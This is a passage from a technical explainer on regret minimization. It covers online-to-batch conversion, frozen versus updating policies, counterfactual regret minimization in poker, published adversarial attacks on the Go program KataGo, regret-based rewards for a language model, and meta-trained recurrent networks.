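The left side is the expected excess loss of the averaged weights. With $D=G=1$ and a million training steps, online gradient descent has regret of at most 1,000, so the excess is at most 0.001 per round. Orabona proves that no algorithm can improve the general regret bound by more than a constant factor.

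A bound that holds in expectation can still fail on some training runs. *Provable Guarantees for Gradient-Based Meta-Learning* (Khodak, Balcan and Talwalkar, 2019) gives a version for losses between 0 and 1 that fails with probability at most $\delta$, which adds $\sqrt{(8/T)\ln(1/\delta)}$ to the bound. After a million steps, 99% confidence adds about 0.006 to the original 0.001.

Only the step to the average requires convexity. Without it, a setting picked uniformly at random from the run still has an expected excess loss of at most $\mathbb{E}[R_T]/T$. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also give a method that scores each setting on the examples that arrived after training produced it, adds a penalty that grows as fewer such examples remain, and keeps the setting with the lowest total. With high probability, the expected loss of that setting is close to the average loss over the whole run, or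 lower.

Part of this argument applies to deep networks. When a network trains for a single pass over independent data, its average training loss is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss of a randomly chosen checkpoint, whatever the optimizer. But the estimate doesn't show how close that checkpoint is to the best possible weights, because the regret of the run is unknown. It also fails on a second pass, because the network has already trained on the examples. Examples that depend on one another, such as successive frames of a video, cause a similar problem on the first pass. *Generalization Bounds for Dependent Data using Online-to-Batch Conversion* (2024) studies the conversion without assuming independence.

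### Averaged and final weights

The basic conversion does not cover the last weights of a run, yet developers often release those or something close to them. Cutkosky (2019) points out in *Anytime Online-to-Batch Conversions, Optimism, and Acceleration* that there is usually very little theory about any individual $w_t$. In the example with a million steps, each step moves the weights by at most 0.001. A thousand consecutive steps in a bad direction could move them from the best setting to one whose loss is 1 higher, while adding only about 500 to the regret. Independent data make such a streak unlikely, but a regret bound of 1,000 does not rule it out.

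Cutkosky solves this by changing where training computes the gradient. An online learner proposes $w_t$ as before, but training uses the average $x_t$ of the first $t$ proposals as the weights. Training computes the gradient $g_t$ at $x_t$ and passes it to the learner, whose loss for the round is $g_t\cdot w_t$.

The proof rests on a property of running averages, $x_t-w_t=(t-1)(x_{t-1}-x_t)$. Using the tangent inequality twice gives, in expectation,

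$$L(x_t)-L(u)\le g_t\cdot(x_t-u)\le g_t\cdot(w_t-u)+(t-1)\big(L(x_{t-1})-L(x_t)\big).$$

After moving the last term to the left, adding up the rounds cancels every loss except $L(x_T)$ and $L(u)$:

$$T\,\mathbb{E}[L(x_T)-L(u)]\le\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}g_t\cdot(w_t-u).$$

The right side is the learner's expected regret, so the last weights $x_T$ have the same bound as the average in the basic conversion. The result holds at every step, so a developer can stop training at any time and keep the current weights, provided that the learner's regret bound holds at that time. The result does not apply to the last weights of ordinary gradient descent, which computes its gradients at $w_t$.

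*Optimistic Online-to-Batch Conversions for Accelerated Convergence and Universality* (Yan, Zhao and Zhou, 2025) explains why this small change also helps training converge faster. The running average moves by only about $1/t$ in round $t$, so on smooth losses each gradient is a good prediction of the next. Methods that exploit this shrink the excess loss at a rate of $1/T^2$ when the gradients are exact, compared with $1/\sqrt{T}$ for the basic conversion. Yan and colleagues reach the $1/T^2$ rate with plain online gradient descent as the learner.

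Uniform averaging counts the first, untrained weights as much as the last, which seems wasteful. In *Adaptive Weighted Averaging*, Bhaskara, Cutkosky and colleagues (2026) look for a weighting that is never worse in expectation than picking at random and sometimes better. Suppose that two settings of the weights answer correctly 90% and 50% of the time, and that a developer, not knowing this, tests each on one example. Choosing the one that passes, or flipping a coin if the results match, gives an expected accuracy of 78%, compared with 70% for random choice. The tests must be independent. Bhaskara and colleagues show that if one result can influence later candidates, as the loss on a training batch influences later weights, no rule can do better than random choice in some cases without doing worse in others.

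Averages matter in self-play too, where the regret guarantee usually concerns the average of the strategies played rather than the final one.

### A small excess loss, repeated

The conversion gives the frozen network a low average loss on new data from the training distribution, but the network can still fail every time on a rare kind of input. Suppose a network reads invoices perfectly except for one layout, which makes up one invoice in a thousand and always causes a loss of 1. Its average excess loss is 0.001, exactly what the bound allows. Over 100 million invoices, the layout appears about 100,000 times, and the network misreads it every time, even if somebody corrects each mistake, because corrections changed the weights only during training.

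The bounds differ in the same way. Over $n$ deployed rounds, the frozen network's regret bound is $0.001n$, or 100,000 for 100 million rounds. If online gradient descent keeps running for those rounds with its step size reduced to 0.0001, its regret is at most $\sqrt{n}$, or 10,000.

Both figures are upper bounds, so they do not show that the frozen network will do worse. If training found the exact optimum, the frozen network would have no excess loss while the data stayed the same, whereas a learner that kept updating would keep moving away from the optimum in response to random variation. (The comparator here is the setting with the lowest expected loss. The best setting in hindsight can do slightly better by luck, which adds at most 10,000 to the expected regret over 100 million rounds.) The frozen network has the lower bound for deployments shorter than a million rounds. Over 10,000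 rounds, its bound is 10, compared with 100 for a learner that starts from scratch.

But starting from scratch would discard what the network learned in training. Orabona notes that the regret bound for gradient descent depends on the distance between the starting point and the comparator. If the trained weights lie within 0.1 of the best setting for the new data, a learner that starts from them and uses a suitable step size has a regret bound of 1,000 rather than 10,000 over 100 million rounds.

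Khodak and colleagues prove a similar result for a sequence of tasks with convex losses. If the best settings for all the tasks lie within a region of diameter $D^*$, a learned starting point reduces the average regret per $m$-round task to order $D^*\sqrt{m}$ after enough tasks. More tasks do not reduce it to zero, because the learner can still incur some loss on each new task before adapting to it. A frozen network can have the same good starting point, but without updates or memory it cannot move from there to the best setting for the task.

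### Regret of a fixed mix

The bound of 0.001 per round also depends on the data staying the same. If the data change, the regret of a policy that cannot respond can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The proof for two actions takes a few lines.

Suppose a memoryless network sees the same input in each of $T$ rounds and plays left with a fixed probability $p$ and right otherwise. For any $p$, it plays at least one of the two actions with probability at most $1/2$. Let that action have a loss of 0 and the other a loss of 1 in every round. The network's expected loss is then at least $T/2$, while always playing the action with zero loss would give a total loss of 0, so the network's regret is at least $T/2$.

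These losing sequences are as simple as possible, since the same action is right in every round. An even mix limits the regret to $T/2$ but incurs it on both sequences. With $N$ actions, the least likely one has a probability of at most $1/N$, so making it the only good action gives a regret of at least $(1-1/N)T$, which is 90% of the maximum for ten actions.

The proof assumes that the input does not reveal which action is good. A memoryless network can be trained to respond to a change visible in its input, such as a sign above the left-hand lever, but it cannot respond to a change that appears only in the losses.

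### When the payoffs swap

A network trained where left was nearly always the better action might play left 99% of the time. If the payoffs swap for 1,000 rounds after release, so that left has a loss of 1 and right a loss of 0, the network's expected loss is 990. Always playing right would have had a loss of 0, so the network's expected regret is 990.

Hedge, a close relative of weighted majority, would recover quickly. In the version Hazan gives, it differs from weighted majority only in its update. After every round, Hedge multiplies each action's weight by $e^{-\varepsilon\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the action's loss. For $K$ actions and a suitable $\varepsilon$, its regret over $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln K}$, as *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) recounts. For two actions and 1,000 rounds, that is about 19.

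The bound holds for every sequence of losses between 0 and 1. According to *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018), no algorithm can guarantee a bound that grows more slowly, and a version that does not need $T$ in advance has a bound of $\sqrt{T\ln K}$, or about 26 here.

The actual losses are also easy to calculate on such a simple sequence. The best $\varepsilon$ for the bound is about 0.074, and the table uses it for both versions of Hedge. The second version starts from the trained network's preference, with weights of 0.99 and 0.01. One action always has zero loss, so each expected loss is also a regret.

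| Policy | Expected loss if the payoffs swap | Expected loss if they stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, left 99% of the time | 990 | 10 |
| Frozen, even mix | 500 | 500 |
| Hedge from equal weights | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Hedge from 99-to-1 weights | 62 | 0.1 |

The last row suggests that the trained preference itself does limited harm. With updates, it leads to a loss of about 62 before the rule switches to right, compared with 990 without updates. A frozen network with memory could also avoid most of the loss if its weights computed something like Hedge from the losses it observed.

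The comparison favors Hedge because Hedge starts at the moment of the swap. If it had already run for 1,000 rounds in which left was the good action, the weight of right would be tiny at the swap, and the two weights would become equal again only after another 1,000 rounds of losses on left. Hedge would lose about 991 after the swap, slightly more than the frozen network. Its regret over all 2,000 rounds would still be only about 0.5, since either fixed action would have lost 1,000.

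A no-regret guarantee for a long period does not ensure quick recovery within that period. Quick recovery requires either a rule that restarts or gives less weight to old losses, or a guarantee for every shorter stretch, such as the one for gradient descent with a constant step size.

### The case for freezing

Freezing makes sense when the world is stable. A network that is already close to optimal has little to gain from updates, and because losses are noisy in practice, updates partly follow chance variation. In the table, Hedge, starting from equal weights, loses 9.6 over 1,000 unchanged rounds while learning that left is better, almost as much as the frozen network loses by playing right 1% of the time.

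Updates also need feedback. Hedge uses the loss of both actions in every round, but a deployed system often observes only the result of the action it took, or nothing at all. If no losses arrive, Hedge keeps its starting probabilities, so it is a fixed mix and the proof above applies to it too.

Corrupted feedback can be worse for a learner than no feedback. *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (2021) cites a result for Hedge when an adversary alters losses drawn from a fixed distribution. The regret bound grows by a term of order $C$, the total amount of corruption. A few false reports therefore add little to Hedge's regret, but corruption in every round can add a constant amount per round.

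Suppose left remains the good action for 1,000 rounds, but every loss report is inverted. The frozen network does not use the reports and loses 10. Hedge, starting from 99-to-1 weights, updates on them, switches to right and loses about 938. The same rule lost only 62 on the swapped payoffs.

The rule receives identical reports in the two cases, so it plays left with the same probabilities in both. In every round, left is wrong in one case and right is wrong in the other, so any rule's expected losses in the two cases add up to 1,000, as the frozen network's 990 and 10 do. No rule can do better in one case without doing worse in the other, so a developer deciding whether to restore updates after release has to judge whether the payoffs or the reports are more likely to change.

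## Reinforcement learning and self-play

In reinforcement learning, the system acts while it trains. A program learning a board game plays many thousands of games, and the weights that choose its moves change in response to the results. The player gradually stops making mistakes that lose games, so it appears to be minimizing regret itself. After release, the update rule is gone but the policy still chooses moves, so the change is hard to see from outside. Regret measures only how much reward the policy loses, whether or not the policy has come to pursue reward.

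### Multiplicative weights in every state

For a small problem, the policy can be a table. Each row is a state, meaning a situation the system can be in, and holds a probability for every action. In the softmax version, each entry has its own weight $\theta(s,a)$, and the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is proportional to $e^{\theta(s,a)}$. Natural policy gradient changes the weights in the direction that raises expected reward, after rescaling the gradient according to how strongly each weight affects the action probabilities. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) writes the result as

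$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_k(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta Q_k(s,a)}}{Z_k(s)}.$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the policy at step $k$ of training, and $Q_k(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi_k$. $Z_k(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

This update is Hedge with rewards in place of losses. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) points out that it is identical to multiplicative weights, the family of rules that includes Hedge. The update is applied separately in each state. If two actions in a state have values of 1 and 0, and $\eta=1$, the probability of the better one rises from 0.5 to 0.73 after one update, 0.88 after two and 0.993 after five.

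Low regret in every state leads to a good policy overall. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy, $V^*$ its expected total reward and $V_k$ that of $\pi_k$. Rewards further in the future count for less, by a factor $\gamma<1$ per step. A standard identity gives

$$V^*-V_k=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^*(s)\,\big[Q_k(s,\pi^*(s))-V_k(s)\big],$$

where $d^*(s)$ is the share of its time that the best policy spends in state $s$, with later steps discounted, and $V_k(s)$ is the expected reward of $\pi_k$ from that state. The bracket is what step $k$ adds to the regret of the Hedge copy in state $s$, measured against the best policy's action there. Hedge keeps each copy's regret over $K$ steps to order $\sqrt{K}$, so the average shortfall of the policies shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt{K}$.

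That argument holds even if an adversary chooses the values $Q_k$. In an ordinary training problem, the values depend only on the policy, and faster rates are possible. According to *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025), researchers first proved a $1/K$ rate for the tabular setting and later improved it to an exponential rate.

Eyal Even-Dar, Sham Kakade and Yishay Mansour used the same construction in 2009 for a harder problem. In their setting, the rewards change from round to round, while the rules for moving between states stay fixed and known. They placed a no-regret rule in every state, gave it the current action values as feedback, and got regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ against the best fixed policy. Their learner never stops updating. If a developer instead stops natural policy gradient after the five updates above, the probability stays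 at 0.993 even if the two actions later exchange values.

### From tables to networks

Much of this argument fails for neural networks. An update to a table can change one row without affecting the others, but changing one weight in a network usually alters the policy in many states at once. An update that lowers regret in one state can raise it in another, so the states no longer run separate copies of Hedge. The theory becomes difficult even in settings far simpler than a network. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* studies a single state and a policy built from a fixed list of features of each action. Earlier work had left open whether the plain policy gradient always reaches the best action in this setting, even when the features can represent the rewards perfectly.

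The plain gradient also behaves differently from the natural one. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives its formula for tables,

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial\theta(s,a)}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,d_k(s)\,\pi_k(a\mid s)\,A_k(s,a),$$

where $d_k(s)$ is how often the current policy visits the state, and $A_k(s,a)=Q_k(s,a)-V_k(s)$ is the action's advantage. If the policy spends 1% of its time in a state and picks the best action there 1% of the time, those two factors shrink the update ten-thousandfold. The natural gradient cancels both. The plain gradient still reaches the best policy in a table, at a rate of $1/K$, but the constant in that rate depends on the problem and the starting point, and it can be bad.

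Both formulas assume exact action values, but in practice a program estimates them from its own experience. The identity above weights each state by how often the *best* policy would visit it. A program with a weak policy may never reach the states that the best policy would visit, and so has no data on them.

### Reward lost in training and the final policy

A training run that loses a lot of reward can produce a better policy than one that loses little. For example, suppose a developer trains for 10,000 rounds on two slot machines, one that gives a point with probability 0.6 and one with probability 0.5, and then releases a policy that always plays one machine.

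One learner alternates between the machines throughout training. Its expected loss is 500 points compared with always playing the better machine, but after 5,000 tries of each it is almost certain to release a policy that plays the better one. A second learner tries each machine 20 times and then stays with whichever gave more points, flipping a coin if they tie. Its expected loss in training is only about 265 points, but in about 26% of runs it settles on the worse machine and releases a policy that plays it. Averaged over all runs, the released policy loses 0.026 points per round in use, so after about 9,000 rounds the second learner's total expected loss catches up with the first's.

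Whether reward lost during training matters depends on where the training happens. In a simulator, lost reward wastes only computing time, so the developer should care only about the final policy. If the system trains on real patients or customers, any lost reward harms them.

In self-play, where a program trains by playing against itself, the reward collected during training is even less informative. Every win for one side is a loss for the other, so the total is zero however well the program plays.

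### Environments that react

Ordinary regret replaces the learner's choices with a fixed one and leaves everything else as it was. That is misleading when the environment responds to what the learner does. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed policy regret for such cases. If the loss in round $t$ can depend on all the choices so far, policy regret is

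$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(x_1,\ldots,x_t)-\min_x\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(x,\ldots,x).$$

The second sum is the loss the learner would have had if it had chosen $x$ from the start and the environment had reacted to that choice.

A learner can have zero ordinary regret but high policy regret. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses 0 and the other player loses 3. The opponent plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the learner's previous move. A learner that defects for 100 rounds loses 0 in the first round and 2 in each later round, for a total of 198. Against the same opposing moves, constant cooperation would have lost 298, so the learner's ordinary regret is zero. But if the learner had always cooperated, tit-for-tat would have cooperated too, and the learner would have lost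 only 100, so its policy regret is 98.

Arora and colleagues prove that no bandit algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory. Such an opponent can make all later losses depend on the learner's first move, which the learner cannot undo once it finds out. They also show how to convert an ordinary no-regret algorithm into one with sublinear policy regret if the opponent's memory is limited. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) explains that the conversion holds each choice for a block of rounds longer than the opponent's memory. Against tit-for-tat, with blocks of ten rounds, nine rounds in each block show how the opponent responds to a steady choice. The bound is somewhat worse because the learner makes fewer separate decisions.

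Reinforcement learning already accounts for some of the environment's reactions, because $Q_k(s,a)$ includes the later consequences of an action and the comparison with $\pi^*$ uses the states that $\pi^*$ would visit. Reinforcement learning does not account for the environment's rules changing in response to the policy, as when customers learn over several months how to get refunds out of a chatbot.

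### Counterfactual regret minimization

Poker programs are the clearest case of regret minimization producing a fixed policy that has its own guarantee. The guarantee concerns a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Martin Zinkevich and co-authors introduced counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) in 2007. CFR approaches a Nash equilibrium by minimizing regret separately at each information set, as *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes. An information set is everything a player can see when making a decision: the player's own card, any public cards and the betting so far.

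The algorithm plays both sides and makes many passes through the game. Each pass has four steps:

1. At every information set, choose each action with probability proportional to its total regret so far, counting negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, choose evenly.
2. Work out the value of each action there, assuming that both players follow their current strategies afterwards. Multiply it by the probability that the deal and the opponent's play lead to this point, leaving out the player's own earlier choices.
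3. Add the difference between each action's value and the value of the current mix to that action's total regret.
4. Add the current strategy to a running average, weighted by the probability that the player's own choices lead to this point.

Kuhn poker is small enough to work through by hand. The deck is a Jack, a Queen and a King. Two players each put in one chip and receive one card, then play a single round of betting with bets of one chip. Suppose a player holds the Queen and the opponent, acting first, has bet. Folding loses one chip, while calling wins two against the Jack and loses two against the King.

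In the first pass, the opponent bets half the time with either card. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that in the second pass the opponent always bets with the King and never with the Jack. The multiplier in step 2 is 1/6 in both passes, so we omit it from the table.

| Pass | Chance of calling | Value of calling | Value of folding | Value of the mix | Total regret, call | Total regret, fold |
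|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The player starts with an even mix, switches to always calling when calling turns out better, and returns to an even mix when the bluffs stop. At equilibrium, the player calls here a third of the time, just often enough that bluffing with the Jack gains nothing.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium as their average regret approaches zero, even if their current strategies keep changing. Suppose each player's average regret is at most $\varepsilon$, and the first player has won an average of $v$ chips per pass. No fixed strategy would have won the first player more than $v+\varepsilon$ per pass against the second player's strategies. A fixed strategy gets the same average result against each of those strategies in turn as it does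 against their average, so the first player can't win more than $v+\varepsilon$ against the second player's average strategy. By the same reasoning, the first player's average strategy wins at least $v-\varepsilon$ against any strategy. If both players use their average strategies, neither can therefore gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by switching to another strategy.

A developer can freeze this average strategy and deploy it. Unlike the frozen networks of the previous section, it has a guarantee that holds against every opponent, even one that has studied it. The guarantee limits how much the strategy can lose but does not ensure low regret, and it applies only to two-player zero-sum games. With more players or partly shared interests, averaging no-regret strategies does not in general produce a Nash equilibrium.

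### An opponent who always plays rock

Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference between the two guarantees. A win scores 1 point and a loss −1. When two Hedge learners play each other, their strategies tend to cycle from too much rock to too much paper to too much scissors, while their average strategies approach the equilibrium, which plays each move one third of the time. The equilibrium strategy has an expected score of zero against every opponent, so nobody can exploit it.

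Suppose the opponent always plays rock. The frozen equilibrium strategy wins a third of the rounds, loses a third and ties the rest, so its expected score is zero. Playing paper every time would win a point per round, so the strategy's expected regret is 1,000 after 1,000 rounds.

Hedge would have collected at least 953 of those points in expectation, because its regret bound for three actions, 1,000 rounds and payoffs between −1 and 1 is about 47. Its worst-case guarantee is weaker than that of the frozen strategy, which cannot lose in expectation. The expected scores of the three fixed actions always add up to zero, so the best of them scores at least zero, and an opponent who anticipates Hedge perfectly can beat it by at most 47 points in expectation. Risking 47 points for a chance at 953 seems worthwhile in a long match against unknown opponents, but a casino might prefer the frozen strategy.

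### Attacks on KataGo

Go is also a two-player zero-sum game, so a program that reached equilibrium would be safe from exploitation after its policy was frozen. The Go program KataGo trains a neural network by self-play, using a procedure modeled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. The network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, a tree search examines possible continuations, and training adjusts the network to match the search results. Idealized forms of self-play provably reach equilibrium, but KataGo's training resembles them only loosely and keeps the latest network rather than an average over the run.

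In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested how far the strongest KataGo network was from equilibrium. They trained an attacker only on its own moves in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but not see its weights. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then later ones, and finally versions that searched more deeply.

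Wang and colleagues' first attacker got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early and won 99.9% of games. After they blocked that trick with a hard-coded rule, a second attacker learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until the move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits (tree-search steps) per move, which is enough search to make KataGo far stronger than any human. Even at 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the attacker won 72% of 50 games.

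The attacker plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs. Training it took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, but one of the researchers, a strong player, learned its method from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. An equilibrium player would win at least half of its games against any opponent, averaged over both colors. KataGo's strength against ordinary opponents had given no indication that it fell short of this standard.

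KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the new networks, and it won 47% of 400 games. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defense and two other defenses. One alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in local patches, with a vision transformer, in case the convolutional architecture caused the weakness. Each row of the table shows a ring attack by an attacker trained against that version.

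| Version of the victim | Search (visits per move) | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, no defense | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022 network, no defense | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 network, practice positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 network, more practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 network, positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
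| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses made attacks harder. After nine rounds, the final version usually beat all nine attackers it had trained against, and an attacker developed separately won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Finding attacks also took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. But the networks learned to handle particular ring shapes and failed on new ones that human players find no harder. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may rarely explore such positions.

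These results combine two failures. Training left KataGo far from equilibrium, and because it was then frozen, it kept losing in the same way. The second failure would be easy to reduce against an attacker that never changes. A program could use Hedge to choose before each game between KataGo and an amateur-level policy that always beats the attacker. If it learned after each game how both would have done, it would lose at most about 19 of 1,000 games in expectation, compared with KataGo's 973. But a real attacker could retrain against the new program. Policy regret includes that reaction, which ordinary regret leaves out. Tseng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, defenses that update the victim while attackers are still learning to exploit it.

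A human has since beaten KataGo by more conventional play. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reported that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match 2–1 in July 2026 after months of studying the program. He had a two-stone head start, which by the AI evaluation gave him a 99% chance of winning the last game before it began. The result suggests that the gap between KataGo and the best humans in normal play is smaller than many experts had thought, although Shin said he could not be confident of winning consistently on the same terms. It is not evidence about KataGo's distance from equilibrium, because a perfect player could also lose after giving an opponent two stones.

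### Solver regrets as a reward

Regret can also serve as a training signal for a language model. Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, to play Kuhn poker and Leduc Hold'em, a slightly larger game with six cards and two betting rounds. They first had it imitate about 5,000 examples, with moves from the solver CFR+ (a faster form of CFR) and explanations written by another language model. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward for each action based on the total regrets stored in a CFR solver:

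$$\text{reward}(a)=\frac{r(a)-\text{mean of } r}{\text{standard deviation of } r},$$

where $r(a)$ is the solver's total regret for action $a$, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the actions at that decision. Most rewards in poker arrive only at the end of a hand and depend heavily on luck. This one scores every move separately.

The table shows the trained models' winnings in Leduc Hold'em over 100 games per pairing. The last column is the average result against the other language models tested and four conventional programs, including CFR+.

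| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Chips against CFR+ | Average over opponents |
|---|---|---|
| None | −68.5 | −47.9 |
| Regret reward only | −55.0 | −23.6 |
| Imitation, then self-play with win-or-lose rewards | −103.5 | −72.6 |
| Imitation, then regret reward | −34.0 | −9.8 |

Regret rewards helped, and they helped more after imitation. In Dai and colleagues' results for Leduc, regret rewards alone reduced losses against all four conventional programs, although the paper says they bring no improvement. In Kuhn poker, the combined method nearly matched CFR+, losing 2 chips compared with 36 for the untrained model. With only 100 games per pairing, some of the smaller differences may be due to luck.

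The method does not extend CFR's guarantee to the language model, because the regrets belong to the solver and the model collected its experience against an opponent that moved at random. CFR and the model also use regret differently. If the solver's totals are 2 for folding and 1 for calling, CFR folds two thirds of the time and calls one third. The reward formula turns these totals into +1 and −1, so a model that maximizes its reward always folds, and an opponent could bluff it every time. Dai and colleagues include a penalty that keeps the model close to where it started, which limits this effect but does not produce the right proportions.

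The best results came from letting the model query a solver during play. It then lost only 3 chips to CFR+ in Leduc and 5 to DeepCFR, a version of CFR that uses neural networks, in the much larger game of Limit Texas Hold'em. The solver's recommendations come from a strategy computed in advance, so neither the solver nor the trained weights would change from one hand to the next, even against an opponent who folds far too often. To exploit that habit, the model would need a record of earlier hands in its input and a policy that uses it well.

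## Frozen networks that learn from what they observe

To respond to losses after release, a frozen network needs a record of them. A recurrent network keeps this record in an internal state, a list of numbers that changes after every round. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, describe such a network with two functions,

$$y_t=f_w(x_t,s_{t-1}),\qquad s_t=g_w(x_t,s_{t-1}).$$

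The input $x_t$ can include the last action and its reward, $s_t$ is the state, and $y_t$ is the output, such as action probabilities. After training, the weights $w$ stay the same but the state keeps changing. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, gets a similar effect by reprocessing the earlier text at each step.

### A bandit whose payoffs swap

A thought experiment from online debates about reward compares two networks trained on a pair of slot machines. The first network receives no input. The left machine pays more during its training, so it learns to always play left. It keeps playing left even if the payoffs swap after training ends. The second network is recurrent and receives its past actions and rewards as input, and the payoffs sometimes swapped during its training. After a swap, it plays left a few more times, wins nothing, and switches to the right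 machine without any change to its weights.

The number of failures in a row that should make the network change machines depends on how common swaps were in training. Suppose the better machine gives a point with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the two swap with probability 1/1,000 in each round. A failure on the left machine is nine times as likely if the right one is now better, so each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by nine. After a long run of mostly wins on the left, the chance that the right machine is better is about 0.1%. It rises to 1% after one failure, 9% after two, 48% after three and 89% after four, so the best policy changes machines after the fourth failure in a row. If swaps happened only once in 100,000 rounds, it would change after the sixth.

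Over the 1,000 rounds after a swap, the memoryless network loses 800 points in expectation compared with always playing right, while the best history-dependent policy loses about four. A network that follows that policy has learned from its rewards in the ordinary sense, but we can't tell how from the switch alone, because a network that counted consecutive failures would behave almost identically to one that tracked the probability of a swap.

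### Training across many tasks

If the payoffs never change in training, a recurrent network has no reason to use its history, because always playing left earns as much as any other policy. Meta-training gives it a reason by varying the task. In 2016 two groups, led by Jane Wang and Yan Duan, trained recurrent networks this way with reinforcement learning. Duan's group called the method RL², because one reinforcement learning algorithm trains a network to act as another. It has four steps:

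1. Draw a task from a distribution, such as two slot machines with new payout rates.
2. Clear the network's memory and let it act for a fixed number of rounds, its lifetime on that task. Its input in each round includes its last action and reward.
3. Adjust the weights to raise the total reward over the whole lifetime.
4. Repeat with a new task.

Because step 3 counts the whole lifetime, trying an unfamiliar machine can be worthwhile if the result improves later choices. Training therefore favours networks that explore early and then settle on the better machine. It changes the weights slowly over many thousands of tasks, while the network's state adapts within a single task.

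If $p$ is the distribution of tasks and $R_T(w,\theta)$ is the expected regret of a network with weights $w$ on task $\theta$, meta-training tries to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p}\big[R_T(w,\theta)\big].$$

This average is the Bayesian regret. Minimizing it is the same as maximizing average reward, because the reward of the best fixed machine in each task doesn't depend on the weights.

### Bayes-optimal behaviour on the training tasks

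The policy with the lowest possible Bayesian regret starts from the true distribution of tasks, updates it by Bayes' rule after each observation and chooses the action that is best for the remaining rounds. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019), Ortega, Wang and colleagues argued that memory-based meta-training produces near-optimal policies of this kind.

Suppose a network is trained to predict coin tosses, and each task is a coin whose chance of heads is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After three heads in four tosses, Bayes' rule gives a probability of $(3+1)/(4+2)=2/3$ for another head. The network receives neither the coin's bias nor Bayes' rule. But across the training tasks, heads follows such a history two thirds of the time, so an output of 2/3 minimizes the usual prediction loss.

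Mikulik and colleagues tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, each lasting 20 rounds, for which they could compute the optimal policy. They trained ten recurrent networks on each kind of task. The networks' predictions and bandit rewards were almost indistinguishable from those of the optimal policy.

Mikulik and colleagues also compared the recurrent network's internal states with those of the optimal predictor, which for a coin needs only the numbers of heads and tails. They trained a separate small network to translate between those counts and the recurrent network's states. Translating states into counts preserved the outputs well, but translating counts into states was sometimes less accurate. They suspect that the network stores more than it needs, for example by giving heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads different states. The comparison is better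 evidence than behaviour alone that the networks track the relevant probabilities. In the bandits, however, even untrained networks often had states that translated well, probably because a large random network gives almost every history its own state.

Mikulik and colleagues note that their conclusion depends on the network being able to represent the optimal policy and on training reaching it. Both conditions held on the small tasks they chose because the optimum could be computed, but either condition could fail on harder tasks.

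### Average regret and worst-case regret

Even a Bayes-optimal network can have linear regret on a task outside its training distribution. Suppose that in every training task one machine always gives a point and the other never does, and a fair coin flip decides which. The Bayes-optimal policy tries one machine, stays with it if it gives a point, and otherwise switches permanently to the other. Its Bayesian regret is half a point per task.

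A network could implement this policy by letting the first reward determine which machine it plays in every later round. Suppose that after release, the left machine pays only in the first round and the right machine pays in every later one. If the network starts with left, it wins 1 point in 1,000 rounds. Always playing right would have won 999, so the network's regret is 998.

Another network might switch machines whenever its current one gives no reward, which would earn it 999 points on this task. Both networks earn the same rewards on every training task, so the training objective does not favor either one. The second network is still deterministic, so an adversary could keep it from earning any points.

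Rare tasks within the distribution also get little protection, for the same reason that the invoice reader could fail on one rare layout despite a low average loss.

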